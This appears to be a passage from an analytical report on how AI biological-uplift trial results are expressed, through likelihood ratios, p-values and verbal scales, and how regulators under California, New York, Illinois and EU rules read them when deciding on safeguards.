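"Weak" is the label that readers interpret least accurately. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 papers on how people understand such evidence. In many of the experiments, people give their odds of guilt before and after they hear the expert. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the "effective" likelihood ratio, the one the person actually used. An effective ratio below 1 means the person counted the evidence against the side it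 supported.

People can treat weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it, which Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) call the weak evidence effect. They found it in two experiments with students and online recruits, reported in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*. Participants read about an expert who had compared a mark with a suspect's shoe. Some read that the evidence was 4.5 times more likely if the shoe had made the mark, and others that it gave "weak or limited" support to that claim. The typical participant who read the verbal version became less inclined to think the suspect guilty.

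The same team then tested several formats on 404 people who read about a burglary trial. Morrison and colleagues give the share of participants who showed the effect:

| How the expert expressed weak evidence | Share who counted it the wrong way |
|---|---|
| Words alone | 64% |
| A mark on a line between the two hypotheses | 38% |
| Words with the full scale and its numbers | 32% |
| A number | 13% |

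This misreading matches ordinary speech, in which someone who offers "weak support" for a plan is politely declining to back it. ENFSI warns of the problem and requires experts to add a comment wherever it might occur.

On ENFSI's scale, Active Site's cell culture result is "weak support" for a doubling rather than no effect. If readers of uplift reports resemble those participants, most would take this to mean that AI does not help. People misread "not significant" the same way, so replacing one phrase with the other would achieve little. Reporting the likelihood ratio itself would help much more.

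The effect may also be one-sided, since "weak or limited" support for the defence did not backfire in the 2013 experiments. If uplift reports had the same problem, readers would be reassured by both weak evidence of danger and weak evidence of safety. But the difference may arise because jurors are supposed to presume innocence, and officials have no such duty towards an AI model.

### Numbers and the weight people give them

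People who are given a numerical likelihood ratio usually adjust their beliefs in the right direction, but by too little. In the experiments that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, when participants were given a ratio of a million, the median effective ratio (the one implied by the change in their odds) was often below ten. Nance and Morris presented a ratio of 25, and their participants typically used one between 4.5 and 9. Adding a chart that converted prior probabilities into updated ones did not help.

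Some of this may be due to how the experiments asked for answers. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, gave 541 American adults a description of a criminal trial with either DNA or shoeprint evidence. The expert expressed the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio, as the chance that a random person or shoe would match, or in words. The ratio was 100 ("moderate support") or a million ("very strong support"). Among participants who had to write down odds of guilt, the median participant changed their beliefs as if the ratio were only 1.5. Others ticked a box on a printed scale running from "impossible" to "certain", and they changed their beliefs as if the ratio were between 10 and 100. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people who tick boxes choose a position on the page and pay little attention to the numbers beside it.

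People may also have good reasons to discount an expert's figure. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in every 1,000 comparisons with innocent people, the likelihood ratio for a reported match cannot be more than about 1,000, however rare the DNA profile is. Thompson and Newman asked participants to estimate the probability of a coincidental match, a laboratory error and a frame-up, and calculated the weight that each person's answers implied. Participants who used the printed scale gave DNA evidence roughly that weight, but gave shoeprint evidence less than that. An official who suspected that people in the control arm had secretly used AI would likewise be right to discount a ratio calculated on the assumption that they hadn't.

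In one of Martire's experiments, participants gave more weight to a likelihood ratio of 450 than to one of 4.5, but no more to 495,000 than to 450. Morrison and colleagues compare this with other results and suggest that people may sort ratios into just two classes, small and large, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. This is only a conjecture, but it is worrying for uplift trials, where most ratios are below 100. If it is right, many readers will treat a ratio of 3 and a ratio of 30 alike, and reporting the number alone will not be enough to convey the difference.

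Putting a word such as "moderate" beside the likelihood ratio might help readers understand it, though there is little evidence for this. Morrison and colleagues recommend testing words and numbers together, and advise against using words alone, because "moderate" has no fixed meaning until someone assigns it a range of ratios. They also note that none of the 17 papers tested the most literal wording, such as "slightly more probable if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is".

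### Reading the ratio as odds

Seven successes in the invented trial favour a doubling over no effect by 3 to 1. This raises the official's probability of a doubling from 5% to 14%. Readers can easily misread the ratio as meaning that a doubling is three times as probable as no effect, which would take the official to 75%. This mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, ignores what the reader believed beforehand.

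How often people make this mistake depends heavily on how researchers test for it. Thompson and Newman showed participants two statements of the fallacy and asked whether each was a correct interpretation of the expert's evidence. Among those who had received a likelihood ratio, 86% said at least one was correct, compared with 78% of those who had received a match probability and 26% of those who had received words. These results are weaker evidence in favor of words than they appear, because one of the false statements closely resembled the expert's sentence about the ratio and the other resembled the sentence about the match probability. Participants may have approved the statements because they sounded familiar.

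The fallacy is much less common when researchers infer it from people's odds before and after the evidence. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed participants a video of an expert who gave a ratio of 30 or 3,000. According to Morrison and colleagues, 17% of the participants gave answers that fitted the fallacy. Among those who also heard an explanation of likelihood ratios, 13% did. The explanation did little for correct answers either. Only 7 of 232 people who heard it updated their odds by the stated ratio, compared with 2 of 272 who did not. (These figures leave out people who started from even odds, for whom the fallacy and the correct method give the same answer.)

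The explanation's worked example used a ratio of 4 instead of the ratio in the case. It also started from even odds, the only starting point at which the fallacy causes no error. An uplift report could avoid both flaws by using its own ratio and starting from an opinion that favors one side, such as the official's 5%.

Training or experience may also help. Taroni and Aitken showed people statements from real cases that contained the fallacy. Forensic medicine students accepted them 69% of the time, compared with 15% for criminal justice professionals. But legal experts can still misunderstand what a likelihood ratio means, and Morrison and colleagues call *R v T*, a 2010 ruling by the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, an infamous example.

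### Misread ratios and misread p-values

None of this shows that regulators would be better off with p-values. None of the 17 papers compared the two formats, so they cannot show which one people misread more often. But people certainly misread p-values. Greenland and colleagues compiled a list of 25 misinterpretations of p-values, confidence intervals and power. The people who turned "no significant difference" into "no effect" in the biology trials included AI researchers and specialist writers, who presumably read more carefully than online volunteers whom Thompson and Newman paid 70 cents each. (Those were conspicuous cases, though, and give no rate of error.)

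The two formats also invite similar mistakes, since readers can take either figure for the probability of a hypothesis. In the invented trial, the mistake about the p-value does more damage:

| Successes out of 20 | Chance of a doubling if the reader mistakes the p-value for the chance of no effect | Chance of a doubling if the reader mistakes the ratio for the odds | Correct answer, starting from 5% |
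|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 91% | 75% | 14% |
| 8 | 97% | 89% | 30% |

(The table assumes that a doubling and no effect are the only possibilities.)

Other readers give the ratio too little weight. If the official treated the ratio of 3 as 1.5, her odds of a doubling would reach only about 1 to 13, short of the 1 to 10 at which she would require the safeguard, and she would wrongly leave the model unguarded. She would have done the same if she had read "not significant" as "no effect". But a colleague could correct her arithmetic because the report would still contain the 3, which would not be possible if it gave only the verdict.

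### Whose ratio is it?

In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017), statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argue that even readers who understood likelihood ratios perfectly might have no reason to adopt the expert's. Under Bayes' theorem, a juror multiplies her own prior odds by her own likelihood ratio. If she uses the expert's ratio instead, the theorem no longer guarantees that her conclusion is rational, because the expert's ratio depends on choices that she might not have made.

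Lund and Iyer's main example concerns glass. An expert has ten measurements of how strongly a broken window bends light, and five from fragments found on a suspect. To calculate a likelihood ratio, she needs to know how much such measurements vary within one window and from one window to another. Textbook analyses assume a bell curve for the variation within a window. Lund and Iyer took 49 measurements from a single window and showed that many other curves also fitted them acceptably. The ratio changed substantially with the choice of curve, and the measurements were not enough to determine which curve was right.

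Lund and Iyer propose that experts state their criteria for a reasonable model, calculate the likelihood ratio under many different models that meet them, and report the range. The experts would then repeat this with stricter and looser criteria, to show readers how much the ratio depends on the assumptions. Lund and Iyer call the sets of criteria a "lattice of assumptions" and the resulting ranges an "uncertainty pyramid".

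Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, accuse that paper of attacking a straw man. They write that nobody has ever recommended that jurors adopt an expert's ratio without question. The expert explains how she reached it, lawyers cross-examine her, and the jurors accept, reject or adjust it. Gittelson and colleagues say that experts already test how sensitive their ratios are to their assumptions, and that the choice of model for one set of data often accounts for only a small part of the possible variation. They also fear that demanding perfection of likelihood ratios will protect worse practices, such as flatly declaring a match.

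The statistician I. J. Good gave another defence of the ratio. He assumed that the value of evidence depends only on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Adding the irrelevant fact that a coin landed heads halves both probabilities, but it should not change the value of the evidence. Only measures that depend on the ratio alone pass this test for every irrelevant fact. This is a good argument for using a ratio, but it does not address Lund and Iyer's question of whose probabilities should go into it.

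The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Both think that decision-makers must form their own view and that experts should disclose their assumptions. But Gittelson and colleagues rely heavily on cross-examination, and an official reading a company's summary may have no chance to question its statisticians. The case for publishing a range is therefore stronger for uplift trials than it is in court.

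For Active Site's core tasks, such a range could cover different ways of handling the unknown unaided success rate.

| Treatment of the unaided success rate | Ratio for no effect over a doubling of the odds |
|---|---|
| Remove it by taking the total of nine successes as given | 2.4 |
| Use the best-fitting rate under each hypothesis | 2.4 |
| Average over all rates from 0% to 100%, equally weighted | 3.4 |
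| Treat the control arm's 6.6% as exact | 8.4 |

The first three methods are reasonable and agree fairly well. The last ignores chance variation in the control arm, and only its ratio, 8.4, exceeds Royall's benchmark of 8. A company could publish only the 8.4 without making an arithmetical error, and an official who saw only that figure could not tell that it depended on a poor assumption.

A range can be easy to read. The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* gives the example of fibres that provide "between 10 to 100 times more support" for one location over another. Active Site could have reported that its result would be between 2.4 and 3.4 times as probable if AI had no effect as it would be if AI doubled the odds of success. That range reflects only different ways of treating the unaided success rate. The ratio would also change if the second hypothesis were that AI raised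 the odds by 50% or tripled them, so even a careful range means little unless the report states both hypotheses beside it.

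## What regulators are told and what would change

Officials usually learn about an uplift trial from the company that built the model. The company may give them the counts, an interval or only a conclusion, and the law rarely specifies which. Officials will see better statistics only if companies pass them on, and those statistics will change only decisions that were already close.

### What companies must disclose

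A company normally publishes a trial result in a system card, then compares it with the thresholds in its safety framework, which sets out the model abilities that would lead the company to add safeguards. A July 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, which ran the Opus 4 trial.

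California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish its framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The section contains nothing about sample sizes, error rates or uncertainty, so a company that wrote "we found no significant uplift" would apparently comply.

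The same section forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Reporting "no significant difference" as "no uplift" is misleading, but so many researchers and journalists have done it that a company could plausibly call the mistake reasonable.

The rule on frameworks may be more useful. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised in its framework to publish the counts from every uplift trial, along with a likelihood ratio for a named effect, the state could penalize it for breaking that promise.

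New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and they brought it close to California's law. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", but its transparency requirements set no standard for reporting a trial.

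New York also excludes risks from information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form" without an AI model. An internet-only control arm is a natural way to investigate this, because it shows what people can do with public information. But such a trial tests something slightly different, because a model may help a novice use information that was already public, and the trial would count that as uplift.

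Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. Neither California nor New York requires them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, though an earlier version of California's bill would have done so from 2030, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that the auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models. The company must also hand over unredacted versions of what it published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

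An Illinois auditor could therefore see the counts behind a verdict. But the audit checks whether the company complied with the law, and a company could comply while drawing a bad conclusion from a small trial. The bill also called for machine-readable summaries of risk assessments and their results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. A table of likelihoods for different effect sizes would suit that format.

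### The European Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about statistics than any of the three state laws. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary but gives companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the relevant rules from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

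Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to evaluate their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are accurate in the setting of the test. A company might demonstrate it by, for example, using "large enough sample sizes" or "measuring statistical significance and statistical power".

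These are only examples, so a company may already report likelihood ratios under the Code. They are also vague, because the Code does not define "large enough" or name the effect that a trial should have the power to detect. Hong and colleagues measured their trial's power, which was about 36% for a doubling of the odds, but measuring it did not make the trial more informative.

The AI Office oversees these models for the Commission. According to the Code's main text, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, each company must send the Office a report with all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk. The report must explain how the company scored its evaluations and how the scores compare with human baselines. The company may redact it only where national security law requires. If "results" includes the counts in each arm, the AI Office can calculate likelihood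 ratios itself. Companies publish only summaries for the public, and only where necessary.

The Code also lets companies estimate risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". These words have the same weakness as verbal scales for evidence.

Technical standards give a little more guidance. Under STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers should report the uncertainty in a result as well as the result. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued draft guidance on evaluations, but it covers automated benchmarks, which have no human participants.

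### Ruling in and ruling out

A trial rules an effect in if it shows that the effect exceeds a stated level of concern, and rules it out if it shows that the effect is below that level. A test of "no effect" does neither, because a significant uplift may be too small to matter and a nonsignificant one may be large. Many small trials will fail to rule a worrying effect either in or out, so the default in those cases matters a great deal.

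Anthropic's default is to add safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, requires stricter protections if a model reaches a capability threshold or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these protections in 2025, it said it still didn't know whether the model needed them. The company could remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

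This default also gives companies a reason to run large trials, because a company that wants to drop a safeguard has to pay for a trial large enough to rule out the effect. If officials instead had to prove danger before requiring a safeguard, a company could benefit from keeping its trials small.

The European Code has a similar default. A company may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, after allowing a safety margin for the uncertainty in its assessments. "Statistical significance" is therefore an odd example of rigour, because the usual test puts the burden of proof on whoever says that the AI helps. A company could use a nonsignificant result to argue that its model is safe, when the Code's default implies that it needs evidence that the uplift is below some limit.

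Elsewhere, the Code comes close to requiring that. A company can skip some duties if its new model is at least as safe as an older model that has already been through the full process. To qualify, the company must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". It must also allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". In drug regulation this would be called a non-inferiority test, although here the company chooses the margin.

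### Margins in drug regulation

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse a new treatment could be before the difference matters. They then have to show that the whole confidence interval lies on the safe side of this amount, called the non-inferiority margin. A small trial has a wide interval and will probably fail, so a lack of data counts against the company.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied this idea to diabetes drugs in 2008, after concerns that one of them caused heart attacks. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio of serious heart problems was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to bring it below 1.3. Patients could therefore get a promising drug while the evidence accumulated, but finding no significant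 increase in heart attacks was never enough for approval. The FDA proposed dropping these fixed limits in 2020.

The limit of 1.8 can be applied to Active Site's results, although it has no special meaning for laboratory skills. On the core tasks, the AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm, but the result fails because the interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62. In cell culture, the AI arm did better, but the result passes because the interval ends at 1.62. The interval is narrower for cell culture because 95 people succeeded at it, while only nine finished the core tasks.

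Suppose AI makes no difference and 6.6% of novices finish the core tasks. By the usual normal approximation, researchers would need about 860 people in each arm for a 90% chance of bringing the upper limit below 1.8. For a task on which 55% succeed unaided, they would need only about 50 in each arm. The difference is this large partly because 1.8 times 55% is 99%, and it is easy to show that AI doesn't make almost everyone succeed. A regulator who wants companies to rule out an effect therefore has to consider the difficulty of the task as well as the margin.

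A company could use a margin without a confidence interval by showing that the margin lies outside the 1/8 likelihood interval, or that the probability of exceeding it is low. The FDA has become more open to the latter approach. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian drug trials, under which researchers may define success by a posterior probability. For uplift trials, choosing a level of concern in advance matters more than choosing among these methods.

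### A decision based on nine successes

Royall separated the question of how strongly the data support one hypothesis over another from the questions of what to believe and what to do. Gandenberger objects that evidence alone therefore guides neither belief nor action, so a method that only measures evidence cannot replace methods that guide either.

This is a good objection to likelihood ratios as a complete method of reasoning, but a weaker one to putting them in trial reports, since the official who reads the report can supply the missing parts. Suppose she thinks a model is equally likely to double novices' odds of completing Active Site's core tasks or to have no effect. As in the earlier example, she judges that leaving a dangerous model unguarded would be ten times as bad as guarding a harmless one, so the safeguard is worthwhile if the probability of a doubling is above 1/11, or about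 9%.

The trial favoured no effect over a doubling by 2.4 to 1. This lowers the regulator's probability of a doubling from 50% to just under 30%. That is still more than three times the level at which the safeguard becomes worthwhile, so she should require it.

Officials who start from other opinions may decide differently:

| Probability of a doubling before the trial | After the trial | Safeguard worthwhile before? | Safeguard worthwhile after? |
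|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | no | no |
| 10% | 4% | yes | no |
| 15% | 7% | yes | no |
| 25% | 12% | yes | yes |
| 50% | 30% | yes | yes |
| 75% | 56% | yes | yes |

The trial changes the decision only for officials who began with a probability between about 9% and 19%. According to METR, the trial surprised most experts and forecasters and led several people to revise their estimates of current risk "somewhat downwards". A ratio of 2.4 justifies roughly that kind of revision.

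Suppose the official had instead required the safeguard only if the uplift was statistically significant. With nine successes in total, at least eight would have had to fall in the AI arm. If the AI did double the odds, this would happen only 13% of the time. If a needless safeguard counts as a loss of 1, her rule has an average loss of about 4.4, starting from even odds, compared with 0.5 for requiring the safeguard without looking at the trial.

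For example, seven successes in the AI arm would have been "not significant" but would have raised the probability of a doubling from 50% to 77%. Leaving the model without safeguards at that point makes sense only if a needless safeguard is more than three times as bad as a missed doubling. Few officials would accept that ratio if someone stated it openly.

Likelihood ratios would not have made the trial much more useful to her, however, because even a perfect analysis was almost certain to leave her decision unchanged. Starting from even odds, she would drop the safeguard only if the data favoured no effect by more than 10 to 1, which would require at most one of the nine successes to be in the AI arm. If the AI had no effect, this would happen 1.6% of the time. With the same success rates, the trial would have needed about 410 novices instead of 153 to get past 10 to 1.

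In this case, a badly calculated likelihood ratio would do as much harm as misreading "not significant". If the company reported a ratio of 13 to 1, calculated as if the control arm's success rate were known exactly, her probability of a doubled success rate would fall to 7%, and she would drop the safeguard. The correctly calculated ratio of 2.6 to 1 leaves the probability at 28%, so she would keep it.

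Her assumptions matter too. If she split the initial 50% equally between a doubling and a tripling, the probability that AI at least doubles the odds would be about 23% after the trial, and the safeguard would still be justified. If missing a doubling were only twice as bad as imposing a needless safeguard, the safeguard would be justified only if that probability were above 33%, so she should drop it.

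The consequences are hard to estimate, but companies have published some relevant facts. Anthropic says that its classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers, require a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes block legitimate questions. A missed doubling will be especially harmful if nobody can correct the mistake. METR points out that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers if a later trial shows a problem. It can't do so once it has released the model for anyone to download.

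### The same results in different words

The table below compares the usual wording of four results with wording based on likelihood ratios. It avoids the phrase "weak evidence", which readers often misinterpret.

| Result | Usual wording | Evidential wording |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site, core tasks | No significant difference (5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; p = 0.759). | Four of 77 novices finished with AI and five of 76 without. This result is 2.4 times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds of success. The trial did not rule out a doubling. |
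| Active Site, cell culture | No significant difference (68.8% with AI, 55.3% without; p = 0.059). | Fifty-three of 77 novices succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without. This result is 4.2 times as probable if AI doubles the odds of success as if it makes no difference, and 2.4 times as probable if AI has the small benefit the researchers planned for. |
| Claude Opus 4, planning trial | Uplift of 2.53 times, below the 2.8 that Anthropic considers acceptable. | The scores favour an uplift of 2.8 over one of 5 by 5 to 1 if the ± is a 95% interval, or by 44 to 1 if it is a standard deviation. On either reading, the uplift could be well above 2.8. |
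| OpenAI, experts' accuracy | An increase of 0.88 points out of 10, not statistically significant. | Experts scored 0.88 points higher with GPT-4. The scores are at least 4 times as probable under the best-fitting improvement as under no effect. The study could not rule out a larger improvement. |

The figure of "at least 4" comes from OpenAI's footnote about total accuracy, which implies an uncorrected p-value of at most 0.05. With 25 experts in each group and a one-sided t-test, that means the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting effect is at least 4.1. If the corrected threshold was 0.001, the ratio could be as high as about 150. That range is far too wide to be useful. Reporting the exact p-value would have narrowed it to a single number, though that number would still be only an upper limit on the evidence for any improvement.

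The message about cell culture changes most. An official who reads the usual wording will probably conclude that AI didn't help, while under the evidential wording the result points to a benefit. The message about OpenAI's experts changes similarly, from "at most a mild uplift" to an apparent improvement of uncertain size, which is closer to how OpenAI interpreted its own scores.

For the core tasks, the evidence still favours no effect, but the official now learns that it does so only slightly. This matters most if she was about to treat the trial as settling the question.

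The Opus 4 result would change least, because Anthropic had already compared it with thresholds and kept the safeguards. Under the new wording, Anthropic would mainly have to say what its ± means, and the definition matters more for its decision on Sonnet 4.

### Where better reporting changes nothing

When an effect is large, the way researchers report it makes little difference to what officials conclude. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices solved far more biology problems with AI than without it. The data favour a doubling of the odds over no effect by more than 200,000 to 1, based on a normal approximation to the published confidence interval. An official would reach the same conclusion from that ratio, from the confidence interval or from the word "significant".

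Some decisions no longer depend on what the novice trials measured. Anthropic already treats several of its 2026 models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The company now assesses whether its models could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, and a likelihood ratio from 153 novices in 2025 has little bearing on that.

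Even a carefully reported result can also be out of date. Active Site began its trial in June 2025, and four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to METR. A team of four worked on the study for more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The European Code suggests that evaluators should usually have at least 20 business days, but the trial's laboratory sessions alone took about twice that. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster benchmark tests that companies can run on every model. Under this proposal, officials would always rely partly on evidence about older models and would have to judge how much the newer ones had improved.

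People may also get better at using the same models. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. They warn against treating their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", which would include more skilled users and better tools. The ratio of 2.4 compares two hypotheses about these participants, using these models over eight weeks, and does not include the uncertainty about anyone else.

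Using harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks raises a similar problem. In the Active Site trial, the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Someone trying to cause harm would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks, but might also have more time, money or help. OpenAI's participants only wrote answers, in sessions of up to five hours. Even a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of uplift on written answers would leave an official unsure whether the model helped anyone to build a weapon.

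Withheld data may be the most common obstacle. California and New York allow companies to redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company has good reason to hide the details of a hazardous task, but the number of people who completed it rarely reveals anything sensitive. Counts for each step might do so if they showed which step stops most people. A company that publishes only a likelihood ratio is asking officials to trust its choice of hypotheses and its arithmetic. The counts alone would be more useful, because officials could use them to calculate any ratio they wanted.

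### The case for a fixed line

Regulators have a serious reason to keep a fixed threshold such as 0.05. Researchers set it before the trial and everyone knows what it is, so a company that gets an unwelcome result can't easily argue that it should have been different. Likelihood ratios give a company more choices. With Active Site's nine successes, the Bayes factor for no effect over "AI helps" could be anywhere from 1.5 to 84, depending on how the company defined "helps". An official with no statistical training might be safer relying on a crude rule than on a subtle argument from a company that wants to sell its model.

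Whether a result is significant can depend on how it is analyzed, though. OpenAI's correction for multiple tests changed whether its result for experts was significant, and the choice between two reasonable tests did the same for Active Site's cell culture result. Active Site chose its test before it knew who was in which arm, which protects well against bias, but choosing a likelihood ratio in advance would protect equally well.

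A regulator could therefore keep a fixed threshold but make it more useful by applying it to the upper end of a stated interval. A company would have to keep its safeguards unless that upper end fell below a stated uplift. Before the trial, the company would register the task, the uplift, the type of interval and the method of calculation. With Anthropic's limit of 2.8, Opus 4 would have needed the stricter safeguards on every plausible reading of its ±. Sonnet 4 would have needed them unless the ± was a standard deviation, and Anthropic would have had to specify what the ± meant before it saw the scores.

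This rule would work with an ordinary confidence interval, so it does not depend on accepting the law of likelihood. Reporting only whether a model passed would still discard information, so companies should also publish the likelihoods for a range of effects.

The limit would also have to stay the same after the trial. California allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that disliked a trial's result could therefore legally raise its limit from 2.8 to 4.
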